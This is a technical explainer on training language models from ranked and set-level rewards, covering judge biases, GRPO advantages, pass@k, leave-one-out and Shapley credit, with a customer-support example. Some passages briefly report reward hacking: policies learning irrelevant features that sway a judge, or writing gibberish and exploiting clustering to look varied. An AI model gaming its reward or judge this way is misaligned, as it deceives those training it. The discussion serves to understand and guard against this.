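Fang and colleagues mention the best-known version of this problem, in which painting some of a city's buses a different colour seems to create a new means of transport. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show in *RLHF and IIA* that this problem can reverse a learned reward. Suppose 60% of customers prefer a refund and 40% prefer a repair. If each list has two equivalent refund replies and one repair reply, customers choose each refund reply 30% of the time and the repair reply 40% of the time. The fitted model then scores the repair reply 0.29 higher than each refund reply, although most customers prefer a refund.

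The problem gets worse with longer lists and when the policy already writes mostly the popular kind of reply. Suppose 80% of the policy's replies offer a refund. By Xu and colleagues' formula, refunds get a higher reward with lists of two if more than 50% of customers prefer them. That share has to exceed 66% with lists of four and 76% with lists of eight.

An experiment tested this by asking whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 gave short answers, GPT-4 gave more informative ones, and a simulated judge preferred GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs with one answer from each model matched about 70% of the judge's choices on new pairs. When each list had three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, the judge still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but the reward model's accuracy fell below 50%. The experiment used only one question and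 a small reward model, but the result matches the theory's prediction. The three similar GPT-4 answers split the 70% between them, so each wins less often than the single GPT-3.5 answer.

Asking for a full ranking instead of a single winner fixes the problem in the refund example. Customers who want a refund rank both refund replies above the repair reply, and the others rank the repair reply first. If the company splits these rankings into pairs, each refund reply correctly beats the repair reply 60% of the time. Fitting a model to the whole rankings also puts refunds first, but it gives each refund reply twice the strength of the repair reply instead of the correct 1.5 times.

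Pairwise comparisons can still mislead when judges disagree. If the data compare every pair equally often, the standard fit ranks replies by their average win rate, and adding a third reply can change the order of the first two. Suppose 60% of judges rank three replies B, A, C, and 40% rank them A, C, B. B beats each of the other replies 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. A beats B only 40% of the time but beats C every time, so its average is 70% and it ranks above B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found such a reversal in a simulation. The trained policy almost always chose the majority's favourite of two options, but switched to the other one when a third was added.

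Near copies affect average win rates too, because every copy adds another comparison. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that the standard fit isn't robust to near copies. To fix this, they give less weight to replies that resemble many others. In a case study with one prompt and AI judges, near copies shifted the standard reward significantly more than the weighted one. The support desk can avoid part of the problem by removing near copies before the judge sees the list.

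### Scores that depend on the rest of the list

Tang and Feng state the assumption that the list affects a judge's choice only through its members' rewards. A *setwise* model drops this assumption and lets a reply's score depend on the other replies.

For example, the model could subtract from each reply's score the logarithm of the number of versions of that reply in the list. If A and B both start with a score of 0, adding a copy of A lowers the scores of both versions of A to −0.69, a strength of 1/2 each. B still has a strength of 1, so its predicted share is 1/2, the same as the judge's.

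This improves the predictions but makes the scores harder to reuse. A scores 0 in one list and −0.69 in another, although the reply is identical. If the company saved −0.69 as A's reward, the policy would learn to prefer B for no good reason. When the policy later writes a single reply, there is no list from which to calculate a score.

One way round this is to divide the score into a fixed part and a part that depends on the list:

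r(y, S) = u(y) + v × x(y, S)

Here u(y) is the quality of reply y, x(y, S) describes the reply's situation in list S, and v is how strongly that situation affects the judge's ranking. Fang and colleagues describe models of this kind, in which x can be a reply's position in the list. If the judge favours whatever comes first, v captures this bias and the company can use u alone as the reward. This works only if good and bad replies both appear in many positions.

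The same division doesn't help if the company actually wants what x measures, such as variety, because no fixed reward can capture it.

### Language models as judges of lists

A language-model judge can score replies one at a time (*pointwise*), compare two (*pairwise*), or rank the whole list (*listwise*). Judging eight replies takes 8 calls pointwise, 56 calls pairwise if the judge sees all 28 pairs in both orders, and one call listwise. In its review of earlier work, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that a listwise prompt gives the judge the most context for about the same amount of computation as pointwise scoring. However, ranking a whole list is much harder and amplifies position bias, the tendency to favour replies because of where they appear.

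Pointwise scores are often too coarse to separate similar replies. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts. When the same model rated the same reply ten times, at least a fifth of the ratings differed from the most frequent one. Replies marked as worse in the preference data also scored only slightly below the better ones.

Comparing replies side by side can also make a judge easier to mislead with irrelevant features. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave worse replies irrelevant features that the judge favors. This reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of pointwise ones. A policy can learn to produce such features during training, so pairwise verdicts are riskier as a reward than their ability to separate close replies might suggest.

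The order of the outputs alone can decide many comparisons. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to choose a winner. Swapping the order reversed the verdict for 24% of pairs with the most consistent judge and 53% with the least consistent one. Pointwise scoring doesn't fully avoid the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that when a prompt lists the possible scores with descriptions, judges tend to favour scores in particular positions. For most models, a few random reorderings of the list reduced the resulting error.

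With pairs, the company can show the judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties. Eight replies have 40,320 possible orders, which is too many to try. Instead, the company can rotate the list one place at a time, seven times, so that each reply occupies every position once, and average each reply's eight ranks. This takes as many calls as pointwise scoring, but a reply's rank may still depend on which replies appear next to it.

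Rankings also become less reliable when the policy rarely writes good replies. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) had judges rank answers to questions with known solutions. The judges were worse at placing correct answers above wrong ones when the model that wrote the answers was seldom right. The pattern persisted across 12,184 questions when every list had exactly two correct answers and six wrong ones, so it was not just a result of some lists having fewer correct answers. A support desk should therefore expect the least reliable rankings for the messages its policy handles worst.

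Ranking long lists doesn't seem worth the effort. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook, says that lists typically have four to eight replies and that those with more than 16 add noise without much benefit. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier advice that people should rank no more than seven options.

### Turning ranks into rewards

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several replies to the same prompt. It calculates each reply's advantage as

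A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

*GRRM* (2026) points out that only relative quality matters here, so a reward model that puts two replies in the wrong order can push the policy in the wrong direction. A ranking supplies this information. If the judge ranks four replies, the company can give them rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from best to worst. The average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1.12, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

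Equal steps don't reflect how far apart the replies are in quality. If the best two are almost equally good and far better than the others, the second still gets only a third of the best one's advantage. A reward model trained on many rankings can recover these distances. For example, scores of 2.0, 1.9, 0.1 and 0 give advantages of 1.05, 0.95, −0.95 and −1.05. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes this as a loop in which developers sample eight replies per prompt, rank them, train a reward model with the Plackett-Luce loss and use its scores in GRPO.

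Neither method shows whether any of the replies is good. If all four quote the wrong refund deadline and the judge correctly ranks the politest one first, that reply still gets an advantage of 1.34, and the update makes a wrong answer more likely. Plackett-Luce scores have the same problem, because rankings, like pairwise comparisons, determine them only up to an added constant.

A reward of 1 for a correct deadline and 0 for a wrong one would give all four replies an advantage of zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that such groups contribute essentially nothing to the update, and its training procedure collects samples with non-zero advantages until the batch is full. Skipping these groups avoids rewarding the best of a bad group, but the policy learns nothing from its hardest prompts. Ranks are more useful on those prompts if the top reply is closer to correct, for example because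 it names the right refund policy.

Ranking replies to different prompts together preserves some information about the overall level of each prompt's replies. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) pools several answers to each of several prompts and ranks them all by the model's confidence. Almost every answer then gets a different reward, even when the answers to a prompt are all right or all wrong. If the support judge ranked replies to several messages together by quality, four bad replies to one message would rank near the bottom. But replies to difficult messages would also rank low, and subtracting each message's average would remove the information about level.

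A more direct solution is to add a reference reply to every list, one that the company considers just good enough to send. Replies that rank above it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. If only one of the four beats the reference, its advantage is 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If none does, all four advantages are zero, so the policy doesn't learn to write the best of four bad replies. When fitting a Plackett-Luce model, the company can instead fix the reference's score at 0 for every message, which makes scores comparable between messages as long as the references are equally good. The reference shouldn't closely resemble the policy's own replies, because the judge might then treat it as a near copy.

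## Crediting independent samples when reinforcement learning rewards the whole set

When a support agent asks for several drafts to one customer and sends the best of them, the company cares about the quality of the set. Training then has to turn the set's one score into an advantage for each reply. This section covers replies that the policy writes independently, without seeing the others. (Replies written together in a single output need different treatment.)

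### The gradient of a set's expected score

Suppose the policy writes k replies, y₁ to y_k, to message x, and f is the score of the set. The company wants to raise the average score over everything the policy might write:

J_k = E[f(y₁, …, y_k)]

Because the replies are independent, the probability of the set is the product of the members' probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. The policy gradient for a single reply therefore extends to the set:

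∇J_k = E[f(y₁, …, y_k) × (∇ log π(y₁ | x) + … + ∇ log π(y_k | x))]

This formula multiplies every reply's gradient term by the same set score, which is what broadcasting does. Broadcasting is therefore correct on average for any set function, including variety, however the members' qualities combine.

Giving every sample the set's reward also makes the gradient estimate noisy. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* that the variance of this estimate grows in proportion to k, the number of samples in the set. When each sample has its own reward and the update averages over them, the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/k. Suppose the judge scores eight replies by their average quality, and their qualities vary independently by the same amount. A reply's own quality then explains only one-eighth of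 the variance in the score it receives, and the other seven replies account for the rest.

### Subtracting the value of the set without the reply

Tang and colleagues reduce this noise with leave-one-out credit. If y₋ᵢ stands for all the replies except reply i, the advantage is

Aᵢ = f(y) − f(y₋ᵢ)

The subtraction doesn't change the average update, and the proof takes two lines:

E[f(y₋ᵢ) ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)] = E[f(y₋ᵢ)] × E[∇ log π(yᵢ | x)], because reply i is independent of the others

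E[∇ log π(yᵢ | x)] = Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0, because probabilities always add up to 1

The proof holds whatever f measures. The company can subtract any quantity it calculates without using reply i. In the example with average quality, a reply's own quality now explains seven-eighths of the variance in its advantage.

The method has two drawbacks. The judge has to score nine sets instead of one to credit eight replies, and many of the credits are zero. If f is the score of the best member, only the best reply gets any credit, equal to the gap between its score and the second best score. With right-or-wrong answers, a set produces a non-zero credit only if exactly one answer is right. For eight answers, this happens 39% of the time when the policy is right one time in eight, but only 3% of the time when it is right half the time.

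### How centring changes the objective

Many training methods also subtract the group's average advantage from each member's advantage, and GRPO does this automatically. This only rescales the expected update when each reply has its own reward, but it changes what the policy learns when the replies receive leave-one-out credits.

The average credit in a set is f(y) minus the average of all the f(y₋ⱼ). Subtracting it from Aᵢ cancels f(y):

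Aᵢ − average credit = (average of f(y₋ⱼ) over all j) − f(y₋ᵢ)

Only the scores of sets of k − 1 samples remain, not the score of the full set. The last term adds nothing on average, by the two-line proof. The other term gives every sample the average score of the smaller sets, so the expected update is ∇J_{k−1}, as Tang and colleagues prove.

This matters little for sets of eight, but it can ruin training on pairs. In the earlier example, only a pair with one formal and one informal reply scores 1. If a single reply scores 0, both replies in such a pair get a leave-one-out credit of 1. Centring subtracts their average, also 1, which leaves both with 0, so the policy never learns to vary its tone. A company that passes leave-one-out credits to ordinary GRPO code as rewards would cause this without noticing.

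With larger sets, centring may even help. Tang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on competitive programming problems, scoring each set of eight samples by its best member. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved within a given number of attempts. PPO is a common training algorithm that limits the size of each update.

| Training | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
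|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, separate rewards | 26.2 | 35.1 | 39.8 |
| Policy gradient, leave-one-out | 20.6 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| Policy gradient, leave-one-out and centred | 19.3 | 39.5 | 51.9 |
| PPO, separate rewards | 24.9 | 34.6 | 41.1 |
| PPO, leave-one-out | 21.2 | 41.4 | 51.0 |
| PPO, leave-one-out and centred | 22.6 | 45.1 | 56.3 |

Training on sets greatly improved results with many attempts but made the first attempt worse. The benefit was smaller with an 8-billion-parameter model. On held-out mathematics problems, ordinary training did nearly as well as training on sets, even when the model had four attempts.

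### Four answers, one of them right

If the policy writes more samples than a set needs, the company can average over many overlapping sets. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, do this for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Their method draws n answers and gives each one a reward based on all the subsets of size k that contain it. For right-or-wrong answers, the rewards are:

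- k/n for a right answer
- k/n × (the chance that k − 1 answers picked from the other n − 1 include a right one) for a wrong answer

They also give a leave-one-out version, which averages how much an answer improves each subset. In their experiments they used this second version.

Orney and colleagues use a different calculation, the marginal set advantage, which works for any set function that ignores the order of the samples:

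1. Draw N samples and form sets of n from them, either all the possible sets or a random selection.
2. Score each set and subtract the average score of all the sets.
3. Give each sample the average of these differences over the sets that contain it.

Suppose the policy writes four answers, A, B, C and D, and only A is right. The company scores each pair by its best member, so AB, AC and AD score 1, while BC, BD and CD score 0. The average score is 1/2.

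| Method | Right answer A | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass@k reward: add up the scores of the sample's pairs, divide by 6 | (1 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 1/2 | (1 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 1/6 |
| Leave-one-out: add up what the sample adds to each partner, divide by 6 | (1 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 1/2 | (0 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 0 |
| Marginal set advantage: average of (score − 1/2) over the sample's pairs | (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 3 = 1/2 | (1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2) / 3 = −1/6 |

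The three methods seem to disagree about wrong answers, since one rewards them, one ignores them and one penalises them. But adding the same constant to every answer's credit doesn't change the expected update, so only the gap between right and wrong answers matters. If p is the chance that an answer is right, the average credits over many groups of four are:

- 1/2 for a right answer and p/2 for a wrong one with the raw rewards
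- (1 − p)/2 and 0 with leave-one-out
- (1 − p)²/2 and −p(1 − p)/2 with the marginal set advantage

The gap is (1 − p)/2 every time.

The methods do differ on individual groups. Suppose p is 25% and training adjusts a single number, the log-odds of a right answer. The gradient term is then 0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. The table shows the total update for each possible group.

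| Right answers out of four | Chance | Raw reward | Leave-one-out | Marginal set advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 42.2% | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The raw rewards produce their largest update when all four answers are right, even though such a group provides no information about which answers are better. Subtracting a baseline removes this update.

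Orney and colleagues prove that when the company scores every set of n samples drawn from N, the marginal set advantage gives the true gradient multiplied by N/n − 1. This factor is 1 for pairs from four samples. It is positive whenever N is larger than n, so it only changes the size of the training step.

### Whether leave-one-out baselines break shared credit

Tang and colleagues' proof for leave-one-out baselines covers any set function, as long as the samples are independent. The papers on set reinforcement learning nevertheless reject these baselines. Orney and colleagues argue that all members of a set should share credit and that leave-one-out baselines prevent this, and *SPIRAL* describes the baselines as "strictly precluded".

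The two positions are compatible, because the first is a definition. These papers define set reinforcement learning as training in which every member of a set receives the same signal, so a method that gives members different signals falls outside the definition. But both kinds of method estimate the gradient of J_k without bias, up to a constant factor.

The marginal set advantage is itself a leave-one-out method in another form. Let u be the average score of the sets that contain a given sample, and v the average score of the sets that don't. A fraction n/N of all the sets contain the sample, so the overall average is (n/N)u + (1 − n/N)v. Subtracting this from u gives

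marginal set advantage = (1 − n/N) × (u − v)

As in the two-line proof, the baseline v doesn't depend on the sample. In the four-answer example, u is 1 and v is 0 for the right answer, while u is 1/3 and v is 2/3 for a wrong one. Halving u − v gives 1/2 for the right answer and −1/6 for a wrong one. The identity holds for any set function that ignores order, provided that the company scores all the sets.

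For k samples, centred leave-one-out credits are k − 1 times the marginal set advantages for sets of k − 1. With the same four answers and f as the best score, the centred credits are 3/4 for the right answer and −1/4 for each wrong one, while the marginal set advantages for sets of three are 1/4 and −1/12.

*SPIRAL* also makes a more substantial argument, that value can come from two samples appearing together. Suppose attempts A and B each contain half of a solution, so the pair scores 1 but either one alone scores 0. Leave-one-out then gives each a credit of 1, which adds up to twice the set's score. If each attempt contains the whole solution, both get 0. Leave-one-out therefore doesn't divide the score fairly, but a policy gradient only needs credits that give the right update on average.

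In practice, though, the score of a smaller set may take a lot of compute or be hard to define, as it is when another model has to read all the attempts before producing a final answer. The difference u − v avoids this problem because it compares sets of the same size. It needs at least one more sample than the set size, because otherwise no set would exclude the sample in question.

### How much the choice of baseline matters

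Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, study u − v for sets scored by their best member. They call it the canonical advantage because u is the reward for sets that include a sample and v is the reward for sets without it. These advantages always sum to zero within a group and, unlike the centred credits that use only k samples, do so without changing the objective.

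The leave-one-out credits of Walder and Karkhanis are never negative for such sets, so they don't add up to zero. Subtracting the average credit of the other samples would fix this, but Takashiro and colleagues show that it biases the gradient. Sample i affects the other samples' credits, because another sample gets credit only if it scores higher than sample i. The correct baseline uses the other samples' credits recalculated without sample i, and subtracting it gives exactly u − v.

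In simulations with up to 1,000 possible actions, this baseline reduced variance more as the number of actions grew. This may explain why leave-one-out did slightly better in the toy calculation above, where the policy could only be right or wrong.

They then trained two language models on mathematics problems with sets of two. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, estimated gradient variance at the end of training was 77% lower than with Walder and Karkhanis's credits. With 256 attempts per problem, average success across five benchmarks improved by 2.4% for this model and 5.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Ordinary GRPO remained competitive when the models had only a few attempts.

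### What pass@k training changes

With right-or-wrong answers, pass@k training has a simple effect. The chance that at least one of k answers is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the chain rule gives

∇ pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) use this to explain several methods at once in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. For any one prompt, the expected update points in the same direction as in ordinary training but differs in size. This difference varies most between easy and hard prompts. With k = 8, the update is multiplied by 3.8 if the policy is right 10% of the time and by 0.06 if it is right half the time.

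Pass@k doesn't directly reward variety among correct answers. If two approaches both solve a problem, a second correct solution earns the same reward whether it repeats the first approach or uses the other one. Pass@k can still preserve variety, because training stops reinforcing the policy's behavior on a problem once the policy usually solves it.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens this shift towards hard prompts. With k = 8, the undivided gradient pushes right and wrong answers apart 22 times as hard on a prompt with 10% success as on one with 50%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the set scores reduces the ratio to 2.8. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that this division makes the policy maximise a different function of pass@k. A company that wants to maximise pass@k itself should leave it out.

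Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on MATH, a collection of competition problems, sampling 16 answers per problem. The table shows the percentage of held-out problems that each model solved. Each figure is an average of three runs, with standard errors between 0.5 and 0.9 points.

| Model | k in training | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
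| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 1 | 22.2 | 25.4 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| | 2 | 21.5 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 45.3 |
| | 4 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 47.1 |
| | 8 | 20.7 | 26.8 | 33.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1 | 51.2 | 51.8 | 53.7 | 55.4 | 56.8 |
| | 2 | 49.7 | 53.5 | 55.5 | 57.2 | 58.7 |
| | 4 | 49.2 | 52.2 | 57.8 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| | 8 | 48.6 | 52.1 | 56.3 | 59.0 | 61.9 |

Up to k = 8, both models scored highest on each measure when trained for that measure's k. Training for k = 8 instead of k = 1 lowered the two models' first-attempt scores by 1.6 and 2.5 points, and raised their scores over 16 attempts by 5.8 and 5.1 points. The support desk should therefore choose k to match the number of drafts its agents will read.

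Tang and colleagues' method trains directly for pass@16 by treating all 16 answers as one set, but it reached only 44.8% and 58.6% over 16 attempts, lower than training for k = 8. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this to noise, because 16 answers form 12,870 different sets of eight but only one set of 16.

The first attempt sometimes improves instead of getting worse. On an easier subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, the Gemma model stalled under ordinary training after solving 12% of the training puzzles at least once. With k = 8 it solved 84%, and its success on the first attempt at new puzzles rose from 2% to 27%. While every puzzle is hard, the two objectives push the model in nearly the same direction, so the benefit probably comes later, when ordinary training would keep reinforcing solutions to the few puzzles the model can already solve.

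The company can also change k during training. In one run on MATH, Walder and Karkhanis used k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and k = 1 afterwards. The resulting model beat an ordinarily trained model when both had two or more attempts, and matched it when both had one.

### Rewarding variety and accuracy together

Poly-EPO, a method from Orney and colleagues, multiplies a set's average reward by its variety, which is the number of different strategies divided by the size of the set. The policy generates eight answers to each problem, and these form 70 sets of four.

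Judging each of the 70 sets separately would be slow, so a language model reads all eight answers once and sorts them into clusters. Two answers belong together only if they share an overall approach and the methods at key steps. For an equation with absolute values, for example, splitting it into positive and negative cases is one strategy and squaring both sides is another. The model ignores wording and the final answer, so an arithmetic error doesn't create a new cluster. A program then counts the clusters in each of the 70 sets.

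During training, the policy sometimes wrote gibberish or guessed without reasoning, which could make a set of answers look varied. The judge puts such answers in a separate "cluster 100", which doesn't count toward the set's variety.

Orney and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 53,000 mathematics problems and tested it on six benchmarks. Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20% over the alternatives. These included ordinary GRPO and a method that added a bonus for unusual strategies to each answer's reward, using the same clusters as Poly-EPO. With 32 or more attempts, both of these methods scored below the model they started from. On multiplication and polynomial problems, with a smaller model, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO. The researchers warn that a policy may learn to exploit the judge's clustering, and that sorting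 many long answers in one call may become too difficult.

### When a wrong answer earns positive credit

Under pass@k, a wrong answer can get a positive raw reward, such as the 1/6 in the four-answer example. Walder and Karkhanis say this encourages exploration. But the average update still makes wrong answers less likely, because right answers get larger rewards, and the reward for a wrong answer is no longer positive once the company subtracts a suitable baseline.

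Poly-EPO can give a wrong answer positive credit. Suppose seven of eight answers are right and use the same strategy, while the eighth is wrong and uses a new one. A set of four that contains the wrong answer has an average reward of 3/4 and a variety of 2/4, so it scores 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375. A set without it scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. Half the sets contain the wrong answer, so the average score is 0.3125, and the credits are as follows.

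| The eighth answer | Credit for the eighth | Credit for each of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, new strategy | +0.063 | −0.009 |
| Right, new strategy | +0.125 | −0.018 |
| Gibberish | −0.031 | +0.004 |

In the first row, the update makes the only wrong answer more likely and all seven right answers less likely. Orney and colleagues intend this, because a new approach to a proof may fail at first over a small slip, and a policy that drops it immediately will never learn to use it well. With an added bonus, by contrast, a wrong answer is rewarded only if the bonus outweighs the reward it missed, which becomes harder as the policy improves. A bonus with a weight of 0.5 can never outweigh the missed reward once the policy is right more than half the time.

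A support desk would usually not want this. An inventive reply that quotes the wrong refund deadline isn't a promising first attempt, and a customer may receive it. The company can prevent this by scoring a set 0 if it contains a serious error and scoring its variety otherwise. Every set with the wrong reply then scores 0, so that reply's marginal set advantage can't be positive. In the same example, the wrong reply would get −0.125 and the other seven would each get +0.018.

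### Attempts that help to produce a later answer

*SPIRAL* scores sets of attempts rather than the attempts themselves. The model reads each set and writes several final answers, and the set's score is the share of those answers that are right. Each attempt then gets its marginal set advantage.

A wrong attempt therefore earns positive credit if the model produces better final answers after reading it. Crediting wrong attempts is easier to justify here than in Poly-EPO, because the policy gets the credit only when final answers are right. This method would suit a support desk that uses drafts only as material for one final reply. If customers might see the drafts, the desk would need to score them separately.

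Each final answer has its own reward, so it doesn't need set credit. The method compares that reward with the average for the answer's own set. This separates the quality of the final writing from the quality of the attempts the model had to work with.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with SPIRAL and with ordinary GRPO, using the same amount of generated text for each. When the model wrote eight attempts, combined them in groups of four, and repeated the process on the results, SPIRAL's success rate was up to 13.5% higher than GRPO's. With independent attempts and no combining, SPIRAL was up to 11 times as efficient, although its training had rewarded only the combined answers. The two methods performed about equally when the model wrote a single long attempt or took a majority vote. SPIRAL's advantage therefore seems to depend on using the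 attempts in a way that benefits from their differences.

The unbiasedness proof for unordered sets assumes that the order of the samples doesn't matter. Position bias in the model that reads them can violate this assumption. *SPIRAL* extends the proof to random ordered selections, but in practice it draws unordered sets to get more varied combinations. A company that uses a language-model judge to score sets can avoid this problem by shuffling each set before the judge reads it.

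### Using a different policy for each sample

Independent draws from one policy limit how varied a set can be. In the formal-and-informal example, the best single policy produces a mixed pair only half the time. Two policies, one always formal and the other always informal, would produce one every time. With five approaches, five draws from one policy cover all of them at most 3.8% of the time.

In *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) therefore train five policies together and take one answer from each. The policies share one language model, and each adds its own small set of weights. Leave-one-out credit still works, because the two-line proof requires the samples to be independent but not to come from the same policy.

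For pass@5, however, the credits are all zero whenever two or more policies succeed. Mahajan and colleagues instead pick one right answer at random and give it 1 − m/5, where m is the number of right answers, and give the others 0. If two of the five are right, the chosen one gets 0.6. This credit is biased, but it produces an update for every group that contains both right and wrong answers, and it worked better than leave-one-out on Sudoku puzzles.

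On these puzzles, at least one of five answers was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for a single policy that answered five times. Giving the single policy five times as many additional weights left its result at 74.2%. The policies had learned to solve different puzzles, with only 6% solved by all five and 44% by exactly one. Results with five attempts also improved on the other three tasks (arithmetic, logic and word problems).

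The gain depends on using every policy once. When the researchers picked one of the five policies at random for each answer, they got worse results than with a single policy on three of the four tasks. A single policy also did better on most tasks with only one attempt. The approach therefore makes sense for a support desk only if its agents look at all five drafts.

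## Splitting one set's score by re-scoring its subsets

A support agent can also ask the model for five drafts in a single output. The model sees the earlier drafts as it writes each new one, so the drafts aren't independent. If the judge scores the five as a set, broadcasting that score to every draft still gives the right update on average, because the whole output counts as one action with one reward. But the score doesn't show how much each draft contributed to it. To find out more, the company can ask the judge to score subsets of the same five drafts.

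### Two drafts that make the same point

Suppose drafts A and A′ both tell the customer how to get a refund, and draft B explains how to arrange a repair. The judge's score, f, is the number of different useful points in a set, so the full set scores 2. The company could credit each draft in three ways:

- *Credit alone* is the draft's score when the judge sees nothing else.
- *Leave-one-out credit*, as before, is the score of the full set minus its score without the draft.
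- The *Shapley value* is what the draft adds on average when the company assembles the set one draft at a time, taking every possible order into account.

Three drafts have six possible orders.

| Order | A adds | A′ adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A′, B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B, A′ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, A′ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A′, A, B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A′, B, A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B, A′, A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
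| Average (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Many orders repeat the same comparison, so the usual formula groups them by the set S of drafts that come before draft i:

φᵢ = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of drafts and |S| is the number in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the drafts in S come first.

| Method | A | A′ | B | Total |
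|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the set's score. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025), which divides the reward for one text among its parts, lists this as one of four conditions that together single out the Shapley value:

- The credits add up to the score of the full set, if an empty set scores 0.
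- Two drafts that add the same amount to every subset get the same credit.
- A draft that adds nothing to any subset gets nothing.
- If the score is a sum of two scores, such as accuracy and tone, each draft's credit is the sum of its credits for the two.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives Lloyd Shapley's own version of the conditions. It has only three, because one of them requires both that the drafts' shares add up to the set's total score and that drafts that add nothing get zero.

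Training a policy on credit alone does not discourage repetition. Three copies of the refund advice would receive as much credit as three different points, so the policy could converge on whichever point is easiest to make.

Leave-one-out credit has the opposite fault. Neither copy of the refund advice gets any credit, although removing both would halve the score. Once training subtracts the average credit, A and A′ get −1/3 each and B gets 2/3, so the update discourages both copies even though dropping one would be enough. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem mutual masking. It eases as copies become rarer, because a draft that is the only one with the refund advice gets full credit.

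With Shapley values, the refund advice keeps its value of 1, split equally between the copies A and A′. Subtracting the average leaves A and A′ with −1/6 each and B with 1/3. Training still discourages repetition, but half as strongly.

*MaxShapley* (2025) proves that whenever a set's score is the total value of the points it covers, the Shapley value divides each point's value equally among the members that make it. So if a judge lists the points in each draft, the company doesn't need to re-score any subsets.

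The same rule works when a set's score is the score of its best member. Suppose three drafts score 6, 4 and 1. All three score at least 1, so they split the first point equally. The top two split the next three points, and the best draft gets the last two. The credits are 3.83, 1.83 and 0.33, whereas leave-one-out gives 2, 0 and 0.

Chen and colleagues tested Shapley credit on independent answers to mathematics problems. Their set score is larger when the correct answers differ in content, and wrong answers add nothing. With the weight in their formula set to 1, two identical correct answers and one different one get Shapley values of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.69. Leave-one-out would give 0.41, 0.41 and 0.69. Their method then divides the group's ordinary reward in proportion to the Shapley values. If a fourth answer is wrong, the total reward is 3, and the four answers receive 0.92, 0.92, 1.16 and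 0.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 46.9% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.3% for GRPO and 44.4% for the best competing method that rewards variety. Most of that gain doesn't come from the Shapley value. Replacing it with leave-one-out credit lowered accuracy on one attempt only from 49.0% to 48.2%, and success within 16 attempts from 66.5% to 64.1%.

### Earlier work on teams of agents

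Researchers training teams of agents faced this problem long before language models. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), Wolpert and Tumer reward each agent with the team's score minus the score the team would get if a fixed default replaced that agent's action. They call this the "wonderful life utility"; later papers call it a *difference reward*. If the default is to do nothing, the reward is leave-one-out credit. An agent can't change the second term, so anything that raises its own reward also raises the team's score. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from the other agents' actions. Wolpert and Tumer found that replacing an agent's action with its average action almost always worked better than removing the agent.

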